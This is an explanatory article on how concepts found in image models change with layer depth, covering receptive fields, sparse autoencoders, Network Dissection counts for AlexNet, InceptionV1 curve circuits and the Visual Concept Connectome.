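# How Layer Depth Changes the Granularity of Concepts in Image Models

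## Layers, concepts and four measures of granularity

An image model is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and computes an output, such as the name of the object in a photograph or a list of numbers that other software can use to compare pictures. The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new set of numbers, called its activations. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but not what the activations in the middle layers stand for.

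Interpretability researchers have many methods for finding concepts, which are recurring visual patterns that a model's activations encode and that a person can often describe, such as a colour, a curve, a wheel or a dog. Most of these methods work on one layer at a time, so the choice of layer may well affect the kind of concept they find. Depth is a layer's position between input and output. It is best expressed as a fraction of the network's total depth, because one network may have twelve layers and another a hundred. Granularity is how fine or coarse a concept is. The word covers several properties, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how the two main kinds of image model work.

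### Convolutional networks and the receptive field

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, described a family of networks whose 16-layer member, VGG16, is a good example because its design is so regular. It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a 3 × 3 window of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input one step at a time, computes a weighted sum of the values under the window at each position, and sets negative results to zero. One filter's outputs over all positions form a grid called a channel, and a "unit" in a convolutional network is one such channel. The next layer takes all these channels as input, so its filters can combine simple patterns into more complex ones.

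VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five groups of two or three. Each group is followed by a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square and so halves the height and width of the grid. The number of channels rises from 64 to 512 while the grid shrinks from 224 × 224 to 7 × 7. Three final layers turn the result into scores for 1,000 object classes.

At any one position, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels and on nothing else in the picture. The region of the input image that can influence a unit is its receptive field, and its size follows from the architecture alone. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a general formula for it, which one can unroll into a step from each layer to the next:

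$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (w_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = s_l\, j_{l-1}$$

Here $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field at layer $l$, $w_l$ is the width of the layer's window, and $s_l$ is its stride, the number of positions the window moves at a time. The quantity $j_l$ is the distance, in pixels of the original image, between neighbouring positions on the layer's grid. Both $r_0$ and $j_0$ equal 1, because a pixel depends only on itself and neighbouring pixels are one pixel apart.

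For VGG16 the first convolution gives 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 pixels and the second gives 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The pooling step has a window of width 2, so it adds a single pixel and brings the total to 6, but its stride of 2 doubles $j$. The next convolution therefore adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels where the earlier ones added 2, and the receptive field reaches 10. Every later pooling step doubles the increment again. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, tabulated the sizes for the whole network, of which these are a selection ("conv4_1" is the first convolution of the fourth group):

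| Layer | conv1_1 | conv1_2 | pool1 | conv2_1 | conv3_1 | conv4_1 | conv5_1 | conv5_3 | pool5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive field (pixels) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 60 | 132 | 196 | 212 |

These numbers are upper limits. No training can make a unit in conv2_1 respond to a whole dog more than 10 pixels wide, but a unit in conv5_3 can still respond to just a small patch of brown at the centre of its 196 pixels. Pixels near the centre also tend to influence a unit more than pixels at the edge, because they have more paths to it through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that this influence falls off roughly as a bell curve and that the area that matters in practice is only a fraction of the theoretical one. In newer networks, the limit exceeds the width of the image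 well before the final layer. Araujo and colleagues computed a limit of 483 pixels for the final layer of ResNet50, a 50-layer network, which is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image.

If concepts from a convolutional network grow larger with depth, part of that growth comes from arithmetic that would constrain an untrained network just as much.

### Vision transformers

The vision transformer, or ViT, lacks this constraint. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model by applying an existing text architecture to images with few changes. The model cuts the image into square patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for an image of 224 × 224. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts an extra token that represents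 no patch, the CLS token (for "classification"), at the front of the sequence. At the end of the network, the classifier uses the CLS token as a summary of the whole image to make its prediction.

In the base-sized model each token has 768 numbers, and the sequence passes through 12 identical blocks. With $z_{l-1}$ for the tokens that enter block $l$, the block computes

$$z'_l = z_{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{l-1})), \qquad z_l = z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_l))$$

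LN is a rescaling step. MSA (multi-head self-attention) moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over all the tokens in the sequence and uses them to take a weighted sum of the tokens' contents. It does this several times in parallel, once per "head". The MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately.

Both equations have the form "old value plus something new". Each block computes an update from the tokens and adds it to them rather than replacing them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If an early block adds the information "this patch is green" to a token, that information stays there unless a later block cancels it. A late layer of a transformer can therefore carry simple information alongside whatever the late blocks have added.

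Attention also removes the limit on reach, because any token can draw on any other from the first block onwards. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) lists a receptive field of 224 pixels, the full width of the image, for all four ViT layers it examines, against 10 pixels for the earliest of its VGG16 layers. How far trained attention heads reach in practice has to be measured. But if concepts in a ViT grow with depth, the growth must come from training, because the architecture doesn't require it.

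### Why single units mislead

To search a layer for concepts, a researcher runs many images through the network and collects the layer's activations as vectors, one for each grid position in a convolutional network or one for each token in a transformer. The length $d$ of these vectors is the layer's width.

The most direct method is to name units one at a time, using either the images that activate each unit most strongly or a comparison of its responses with a labelled dataset. This sometimes works well, but often a unit responds to several unrelated things, and researchers then call it polysemantic. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, treat it as well understood that neurons are polysemantic, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the problem as worse in ViTs than in convolutional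 networks.

The usual explanation is superposition. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), networks appear to encode more concepts than they have dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. For example, a toy layer with two units could represent a wheel as (1, 0), fur as (0, 1) and sky as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then responds to wheels and sky, and the second to fur and sky, so neither stands for a single concept. The two values together still distinguish the three concepts, as long as only one is present. When a wheel and fur occur in the same place, the activation is (1, 1), which points in the same direction as sky. Superposition therefore works well only if most concepts are absent most of the time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, treat the same condition as the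 key to undoing superposition, since one can hope to recover the separate directions if only a few are active at once.

### Concepts as entries in a dictionary

Other methods therefore look for directions that may run across many units. Clustering sorts the activation vectors into groups and takes the centre of each group as a concept. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) writes each vector as a sum of parts, with no part ever subtracted. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These sound like different undertakings, but *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recast the older ones as a single problem, dictionary learning, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, wrote SAEs into the same formula. In words, an activation is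 approximately a code times a dictionary:

$$x \approx zD, \qquad\text{with}\qquad \min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2$$

The matrix $A$ holds the activation vectors, one per row. Each row of the dictionary $D$ is a direction in activation space, and each row of $Z$ is the code for one activation, which gives the amount of each dictionary entry it contains. The expression on the right is the total squared error of the reconstruction. The methods differ only in the constraints they place on $Z$ and $D$. Reading single units is the trivial case, in which the dictionary is the list of units.

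| Method | Demand | What follows for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | $D$ is the identity matrix | As many concepts as the layer has units |
| K-means clustering (used in ACE) | Each code has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere | Every activation belongs to exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis (used in ICE) | The directions are perpendicular | No more concepts than dimensions |
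| NMF (used in CRAFT) | No negative numbers in $Z$ or $D$ | Concepts add up and never cancel |
| SAE | A learned encoder produces $Z$, with few non-zero entries per code | A few concepts at a time from a large stock |

These demands affect granularity before depth does. Suppose an activation reflects both green grass and fur. K-means must assign it to one cluster, perhaps a separate one for the combination ("animal on grass"), whereas an SAE can return the two concepts separately. Basic NMF needs non-negative activations, so it suits layers that set negative values to zero and doesn't apply directly to a transformer's residual stream. ACE, ICE and CRAFT, the three older methods in the table, also start from images of a single class. A dictionary built only from photographs of tow trucks cannot by itself show whether its "wheel" concept would also respond to bicycles.

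Much of the recent work uses one type of SAE, the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up on language models. For an activation $x$ of width $d$ and a dictionary of $f$ features it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, then gives each of the $f$ features a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ adds up the directions of the remaining features, each in proportion to its score, to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all these weights to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ small. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the learned dictionary, and a feature is one entry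 in it, whether or not anyone can name what it stands for.

The researcher has to choose the sparsity level $k$, where a larger $k$ means a less sparse code, and the dictionary size $f$. Papers often give $f$ as an expansion factor, the dictionary size divided by the width of the layer, as *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) does. With an expansion factor of 8 on a ViT of width 768, the dictionary has 6,144 features, and with $k$ = 32 all but 32 of them are zero for any given token. In a transformer, the same factor gives the same dictionary size at every depth. In VGG16, it would give 512 features at the first layer and 4,096 at the last convolution. This difference matters because dictionary size and sparsity together can change how fine the features are even when the layer stays the same.

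The standard check on an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$, the baseline Gao and colleagues used to normalise their errors. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than predicting the mean. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used only SAEs with an FVU below 0.15 at each layer, so that no layer's features came from a poor reconstruction.

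A dictionary can still have a low FVU without containing meaningful concepts. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary of unlimited size with $k$ = 1, which could store a separate entry for every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without capturing any structure. A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate how many features it uses, because some features die, meaning that they never activate on any input. In Gao and colleagues' runs, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

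A more awkward problem in comparing layers is that SAEs are unstable. Fel and colleagues trained the same SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and matched the resulting dictionaries as closely as they could. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, a ViT trained on images without labels, the average similarity between matched directions was about 0.5, where 1 means identical. They interpret this as roughly half the concepts recurring from one run to the next. Rocchi and colleagues add that small changes in sparsity or dictionary size have a similar effect while barely changing the reconstruction error. So if SAEs at blocks 3 and 9 yield different concepts, some of that difference would also have appeared between two SAEs at block 3. Averages over hundreds of features should be less affected than a handful of striking examples, but they may still be affected.

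### Four measures that can disagree

Experiments on depth have used at least four definitions of "finer" to compare concepts across layers.

Spatial extent is how much of the image a concept covers or depends on. One can express it as a share of the image's area or as a number of patches. In a transformer, a concept can depend on more of the image than it covers, because attention moves information between patches. For example, a feature may be active only on the patch token that contains a dog's eye and still depend on the rest of the face.

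Semantic level is where a concept falls on the range from colour and texture at the low end to parts, objects and scenes at the high end. Either a person judges the level by looking at examples, or a labelled dataset substitutes for that judgement. This measure is easy to confuse with the previous one. Kowal and colleagues, for instance, sort concepts into those defined locally (colour, orientation), those defined regionally (texture, shading) and higher-level ones (parts, wholes, groupings). The first two groups are named for size, even though a colour can fill half a photograph.

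Class specificity measures how few object classes activate a concept. A concept that appears only in images of two dog breeds is highly specific, unlike one that appears in images of many classes, from trucks to mushrooms.

Complexity has the least settled definition of the four. Some researchers define it as how much computation the network needs before the concept can be read out of its activations. Others define it as how complex the images that activate the concept are. The two definitions can give different results for the same concept. Detecting green, for example, takes very little computation, but the photographs of foliage that contain it may be intricate.

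Two concepts that a model trained on photographs of animals might well contain show how far the measures can diverge:

| Measure | "Green background" | "Dog's nostril" |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial extent | Large: most of the picture | Small: a patch or less |
| Semantic level | Low: a colour | High: a part of an animal |
| Class specificity | Low: any class photographed on grass | High: dogs |
| Complexity (computation needed) | Probably low | Probably high |

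The nostril is a finer concept than the green background by spatial extent, but it is more advanced by semantic level. People expect a concept like the nostril in a late layer, while the green background belongs with the early layers even though it fills the frame. One study could therefore report that concepts become coarser with depth and another that they become finer, and both could be right if they measure granularity differently.

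### The usual expectation

Most people who work on image models expect early layers to hold edges, colours and simple textures, middle layers to hold parts, and late layers to hold whole objects. Kowal and colleagues call it "well established" that deep networks build concepts hierarchically as information moves through them. In an early illustration from 2014, Yu and colleagues computed VGG16's representations of image patches and arranged the patches on a plane so that those with similar representations were close together. At conv4_1, halfway through the network's sixteen layers, neighbouring patches shared a texture or a simple shape, with slanted lines and arcs in one region, animal fur in another and water in a third. At conv5_3, about four fifths of the way through, patches were grouped by meaning, into regions of cars, insects and dog faces.

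The picture is persuasive, but it rests on a few regions from each of two layers, and it mixes two of the measures because both the semantic level and the amount of image shown increased between the layers. Each patch was the size of the layer's receptive field, which was 60 pixels across at conv4_1 and 196 at conv5_3. A 60-pixel crop of an ordinary photograph will often contain only fur, whatever the layer can represent.

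The expectation is better treated as four separate claims, one for each measure, because some could be true and others false. The architecture of a convolutional network already favours the claim about spatial extent. The training task gives some support to the claim about class specificity, because a classifier's last layers must separate the classes, but those layers can also contain many unspecific concepts. The claim that simple concepts disappear from late layers has the least prior support, especially in a transformer, where the residual stream can carry colour and texture through to the last layer.

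## Single units in convolutional networks: Network Dissection and InceptionV1

The expectation that layers progress from edges to objects owes much to studies of single units in convolutional networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) built an early tool for studying them, the deconvolutional network or "deconvnet". They ran an image through a network, kept one activation in a layer, set the layer's other activations to zero, and passed the result back through the network's own filters to the pixels. Max-pooling discards the position of the value it keeps, so the forward pass stored those positions for the backward pass to use. The output is a picture of the pattern that caused the activation. According to *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, these pictures progress from simple textures in lower layers to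 more complex objects in higher ones.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) pointed out that each picture depends on the photograph that went in, so it doesn't directly show what the unit has learned. In the network that paper examined, Gabor filters (small striped patterns that respond to an edge at one angle) appeared only in the third layer, although most networks have them in the first. Someone also still has to interpret the pictures. The 2018 review called this subjectivity a major limitation, since the people interpreting the pictures usually invented the method.

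### Scoring units against labelled images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection with a score. They merged several existing datasets into Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"), which has about 63,000 images. Its labels cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark specific pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. Software assigned a colour name to every pixel.

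The method then measures how well each unit's activations outline each labelled concept:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position on its grid.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that unit $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of those positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the image and mark the area where the activation reaches the threshold. This area is the mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.
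4. Compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the area that carries the label $c$, by computing the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the images that have at least one label from the same category as $c$. The score is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector for $c$ if its score exceeds 0.04, and a unit that passes for several concepts keeps only the one with the highest score. A layer's overall score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts assigned to at least one unit, so ten units for "dog" count once.

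The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels over the whole dataset, the label covers 16,000, and they share 1,000. The union is 25,000 pixels and the score is 0.04, even though nine tenths of the mask lies outside the label. The best units in some networks score above 0.25 for buses and airplanes. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

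The method is likely to undercount colours at every depth because the mask has a fixed size. The mask covers roughly 0.5% of all pixels, so a label that covers a share $p$ of them can never score above $0.005/p$. The eleven colours together cover every pixel, so the average colour covers one eleventh, and even a perfect detector for it would score only about 0.055. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels couldn't have a detector at all. Most objects cover a far smaller share of the dataset and have no such ceiling.

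### What the units of AlexNet respond to

Bau and colleagues applied the method to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. They used one version trained on ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes, and another trained on Places205, with 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene classes such as kitchen and coast. Colour and texture detectors dominated conv1 and conv2, while conv5 had more detectors for objects and parts.

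The most detailed counts come from human judgements that don't depend on Broden's labels. For the Places205 version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, started with short phrases that raters had written for each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most. Raters then judged whether each phrase was valid, and units that passed were counted as interpretable. The receptive fields in the table below are calculated from AlexNet's filter sizes and strides, using the formula in the previous section.

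| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive field (pixels) | 11 | 51 | 99 | 131 | 163 |
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
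| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Units in deeper layers tend to detect higher-level concepts. Colour detectors make up 63% of the interpretable units in conv1 and 6% in conv5, while object detectors rise from 4% to 59%. However, colour and texture still account for 35 of the 194 interpretable units in conv5, and the number of texture units keeps rising until conv4.

The middle stage of parts usually expected between textures and objects is hard to find here. No layer has more than 17 units for parts, and units for objects already outnumber units for textures in conv3.

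Some of the object counts are probably too high. Two conv1 units count as object detectors even though they cover only 11 × 11 pixels, so the phrases more likely describe something that accompanies an object, such as its colour. Raters also probably judge larger patches for later layers, the same problem as with the VGG16 patches in the previous section.

For these same units, raters accepted 37% of Network Dissection's labels in conv1 and 71% in conv5. The automatic method is therefore least reliable in the early layers, where the simplest concepts should be.

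### Other networks, training tasks and widths

Zhou and colleagues found the same trend in networks other than AlexNet. The higher layers of VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet152, all trained on Places365, a related dataset with 365 scene classes, also had more object and scene detectors.

Zhou and colleagues used only the last convolutional layer for most other comparisons. ResNet had the most unique detectors there, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and they concluded that deeper architectures seem more interpretable. However, the last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels in ResNet152 and 256 in AlexNet, so the ranking partly reflects width. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first.

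Network Dissection also tested the effect of width by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripling conv5 from 256 to 768 units, and training the new network on Places365. Its accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower, but conv5 had many more unique detectors. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more concepts. A wider layer can therefore contain more nameable concepts than a narrower one at the same depth, up to a limit.

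The training task affected which kinds of concepts the units detected, as well as how many. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Zhou and colleagues also examined twelve self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. One that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour. AlexNet also had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors when trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training.

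All but one of the self-supervised networks used AlexNet or a close variant, so their conv5 layers had about the same depth and receptive field as the conv5 layer in the table. Depth and a large receptive field are evidently not enough to give a layer a high semantic level.

### From edges to curves in InceptionV1

Network Dissection shows which concepts a layer's units match, but not how the network computes them. To learn how, a group at OpenAI studied a single network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), one unit and often one weight at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls a set of units and the weights that connect them a "circuit".

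InceptionV1 begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, followed by nine modules, mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs convolutions with different window sizes in parallel branches and joins their outputs. If each module counts as two layers, mixed3b ends about a third of the way through the network's 22 layers.

The group sorted the 1,056 units of the first five stages, up to mixed3b, into families by hand. A family typically contains the same pattern in several orientations or colours. The newsletter Dynamically Typed described the units as progressing from raw pixels to boundaries and basic shapes, then to eyes and crude detectors for very small heads. But mixed3b still has units for simple colour patterns. Some families received months of study and others a few minutes, so the catalogue is a provisional guide rather than a set of measurements.

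The best-studied family of units is in mixed3b. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten units that each respond to curves in a different orientation, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. For one of these units, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the images that activated it most strongly had the right sort of curve. The researchers also drew artificial curves, some of which raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average.

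The network builds these detectors in stages:

- In conv2d0, Gabor filters respond to a short edge at one angle, with a particular side dark.
- In conv2d1, units combine filters that are negatives of each other, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark.
- In conv2d2, units combine edges at neighbouring positions into lines and tiny curves. These curve units also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way.
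- In mixed3a, the curve detectors resemble the later ones more closely but still have this weak second response.
- In mixed3b, the second response is gone.

The weights show how the last step works. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each curve unit in mixed3a to each curve unit in mixed3b. If the two units prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, so the later unit adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, which probably explains why the second response disappears. *Curve Circuits* (2021) tested this account by setting the weights of a small network by hand to follow the same plan. The resulting units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the learned ones, over a range of sizes and orientations.

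The detected curves grow larger from conv2d2 to mixed3b and the response becomes cleaner, but the semantic level hardly changes because the concept is still a curve. It changes in the next module, mixed4a. One unit there responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle, though it first looks like a curve detector with confusing extra responses. Cammarata and colleagues regard mixed4a as the transition from shapes to objects and admit that the labels there are a judgement call. *Feature Visualization*, an earlier article on the same network, also reports in its appendix a marked increase in complexity at mixed4a, where parts of objects first appear. It notes that this layer follows a pooling step, and pooling makes the receptive field grow faster from then on.

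### From windows, wheels and body to a car

In mixed4c, about three fifths of the way through the network, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars. It has positive weights from units for car windows in the upper part of its filter and from units for wheels in the lower part. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of their essay, lists the car body as a third input. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such weights can turn parts into a whole. Suppose each part adds 1 to the total if it is in the right place, and the unit subtracts 1.5 and sets negative results to zero:

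$$a_{\text{car}} = \max(0,\; a_{\text{windows, top}} + a_{\text{body}} + a_{\text{wheels, bottom}} - 1.5)$$

A wheel alone gives zero, two parts give 0.5 and all three give 1.5. A wheel at the top of the filter would contribute nothing. The car is a spatially coarser concept than its parts because it covers a larger area, and it is at a higher semantic level. It is also more class-specific than the wheel, since bicycles have wheels too.

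Other circuits make a concept broader without combining parts. InceptionV1 has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads over several layers, with negative weights between the two pathways. A later unit has positive weights from both and responds to a head facing either direction. The new concept includes more cases than the old ones, but it is at the same semantic level and needn't cover more of the image.

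In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, and no separate unit detects cars. This is an example of superposition. Someone who labelled that layer one unit at a time would find many dog detectors and might well conclude that the network had stopped representing cars.

### Curve detectors that unit-by-unit inspection missed

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave two wide ranges of orientation poorly covered. Some of the units that help fill these gaps are "double curve" detectors, which respond to two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, asked whether the gaps were real or a result of looking only at individual units.

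Gorton trained SAEs on the five stages that the catalogue covers, using ten positions from each ImageNet training image. Training used an L1 penalty on the size of the feature activations, and a heavier penalty gives fewer active features. TopK SAEs instead fix the number of active features. When Gorton tested the mixed3b features on drawn curves, some closely matched the known units, and others responded to the missing orientations, which the network represents in combinations of units.

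Units that had looked puzzling also broke down into simpler features. A previously uncategorised conv2d1 unit was a mixture of brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex edges. One of the double curve units in mixed3b separated mainly into a left curve, a right curve and a leftover double curve. Gorton suspected that the leftover was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and the maximum activations of the two single curve features rose. Changing only the sparsity penalty therefore shifted activation towards narrower features.

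These results can't show how granularity varies with depth. Gorton used an expansion factor of 2 at conv2d0, 4 at the next two layers and 8 at mixed3a and mixed3b, so later layers had larger dictionaries for reasons unrelated to the network. The penalties also differed between layers. Gorton calls the work a very early report based on examples.

Another limitation is that each of the main SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b covered only one branch, on the assumption that features usually stay within one branch. Gorton later trained an SAE on the whole of mixed3b and found many features spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated on the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of superposition across layers. If such superposition is common, a dictionary from one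 layer may contain only part of a concept.

### From unit counts to layers

Broden has hundreds of labels for objects but none for edges, curves or corners. It has only eleven colour labels, so Network Dissection can count at most eleven unique colour detectors in a layer. Some early units also respond to patterns that people would be unlikely to include in a list of labels. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. These units seem to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

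Missing labels can distort the comparison of layers in both directions. An early unit that matches no label lowers its layer's count and makes later layers look richer than they are. But an early unit can also receive the wrong label. The InceptionV1 catalogue reports that Network Dissection weakly matched many apparent curve, boundary and eye detectors in mixed3b to other concepts, often objects. One unit labelled as a cat detector seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left. Such errors make early layers look more semantic than they are and the difference between early and late layers look smaller.

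Later work relies less on Broden's labels but is still biased towards things that have names. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in vision transformers with the 20,000 most common English words and still found a shift from colours to objects. The human descriptions of AlexNet's units show the same shift, so Broden's labels are unlikely to have created the trend, although English also has more common words for objects than for types of edge.

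Polysemantic units are a harder problem because they respond to several unrelated concepts, and a method that gives each unit one label records only one of them. For example, unit 55 of mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units are more interpretable than mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 dimensions of AlexNet's conv5, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it, but it reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%.

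Single units are therefore much more meaningful than random directions, but the test doesn't show that they are the best directions, and Gorton's results suggest that learned ones can be better. Much of the later work on depth has therefore studied SAE features instead of units. Researchers have since found curve detectors in vision transformers too. The early-layer units that Gorton decomposed mostly split into features at a similar semantic level, such as a double curve into single curves. This suggests that polysemantic units distort the list of concepts in an early layer more than the overall semantic level of those concepts, but a few examples aren't enough to establish this, especially for late layers.

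Late layers are wider, which affects how many concepts they appear to have. In the ResNet50 that Dorszewski and colleagues used for comparison, the number of units with a reliable label rises from 32 to 893 over five layers, while the width rises from 64 to 2,048. But width can't explain why the kind of concept changes. AlexNet's conv2 and conv5 both have 256 units, yet colour units fall from 45 in conv2 to 12 in conv5, and object units rise from 22 to 114. In the vision transformers, every layer that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled had 768 units, and the shift from colours to objects still appeared. The share of units in each category is therefore better evidence about the effect of depth than the number of concepts.

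## Concepts clustered class by class: the Visual Concept Connectome

Network Dissection looks for a label that fits each individual unit. Clustering methods instead group image regions that a network represents in similar ways, so a concept can involve any number of units and needs no label. Kowal and colleagues extended this approach to many layers of the same network with the Visual Concept Connectome (VCC). The method takes 50 images of one ImageNet class, such as tow trucks, and finds the concepts that the network uses for that class at each selected layer. It also estimates how much each concept contributes to the concepts in later layers.

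### Cutting images into segments from the top down

The method begins at the last selected layer and works back towards the input:

1. At the last layer, cluster the positions on the grid by their activations, which divides each image into segments.
2. Enlarge the outline of each segment to fit the grid of the selected layer before it. Cluster that layer's activations inside each outline separately, which cuts the segment into smaller ones. Repeat this until the earliest selected layer.
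3. For each layer, take every segment, set the rest of the image to zero, enlarge the segment to the full input size and run it through the network up to that layer. Average the activations over all positions to get one vector per segment.
4. Sort these vectors into 25 clusters with k-means and discard clusters with too few members. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept.

An automatic criterion, the silhouette method, sets the number of segments in the first two steps by favouring tight and well-separated clusters.

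For tow trucks in VGG16, the concepts in the first layer include oriented patterns and the colour brown. The eighth convolutional layer has separate concepts for wheels and for asphalt, and the ninth has one for a wheel on the road. In the thirteenth and last layer, one concept covers whole tow trucks and another covers their surroundings, including roads, trees and the car being towed.

These examples suggest that concepts in deeper layers are higher-level and cover more of the image. Kowal and colleagues also measured what share of the image the average segment covers at four layers of each network. In ResNet50 these layers lie about 20%, 44%, 80% and 98% of the way through the network, and in ViT-B they are the outputs of blocks 3, 6, 9 and 11 out of 12. MViT is a vision transformer that merges tokens into a coarser grid as depth increases. The last two rows give the same measurement for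 an older method, ACE.

| Average segment (% of image) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCC, ResNet50 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| VCC, VGG16 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 15.5 | 46.8 |
| VCC, MViT | 7.5 | 15.2 | 28.1 | 50.1 |
| VCC, ViT-B | 10.0 | 24.4 | 35.8 | 54.1 |
| ACE, ResNet50 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| ACE, ViT-B | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The VCC segments grow with depth in all four networks, including ViT-B, whose receptive field covers the whole image from the first block. But the method partly determines the direction of this trend, because each segment lies inside a segment from the next selected layer and so can't be larger, whatever the network has learned.

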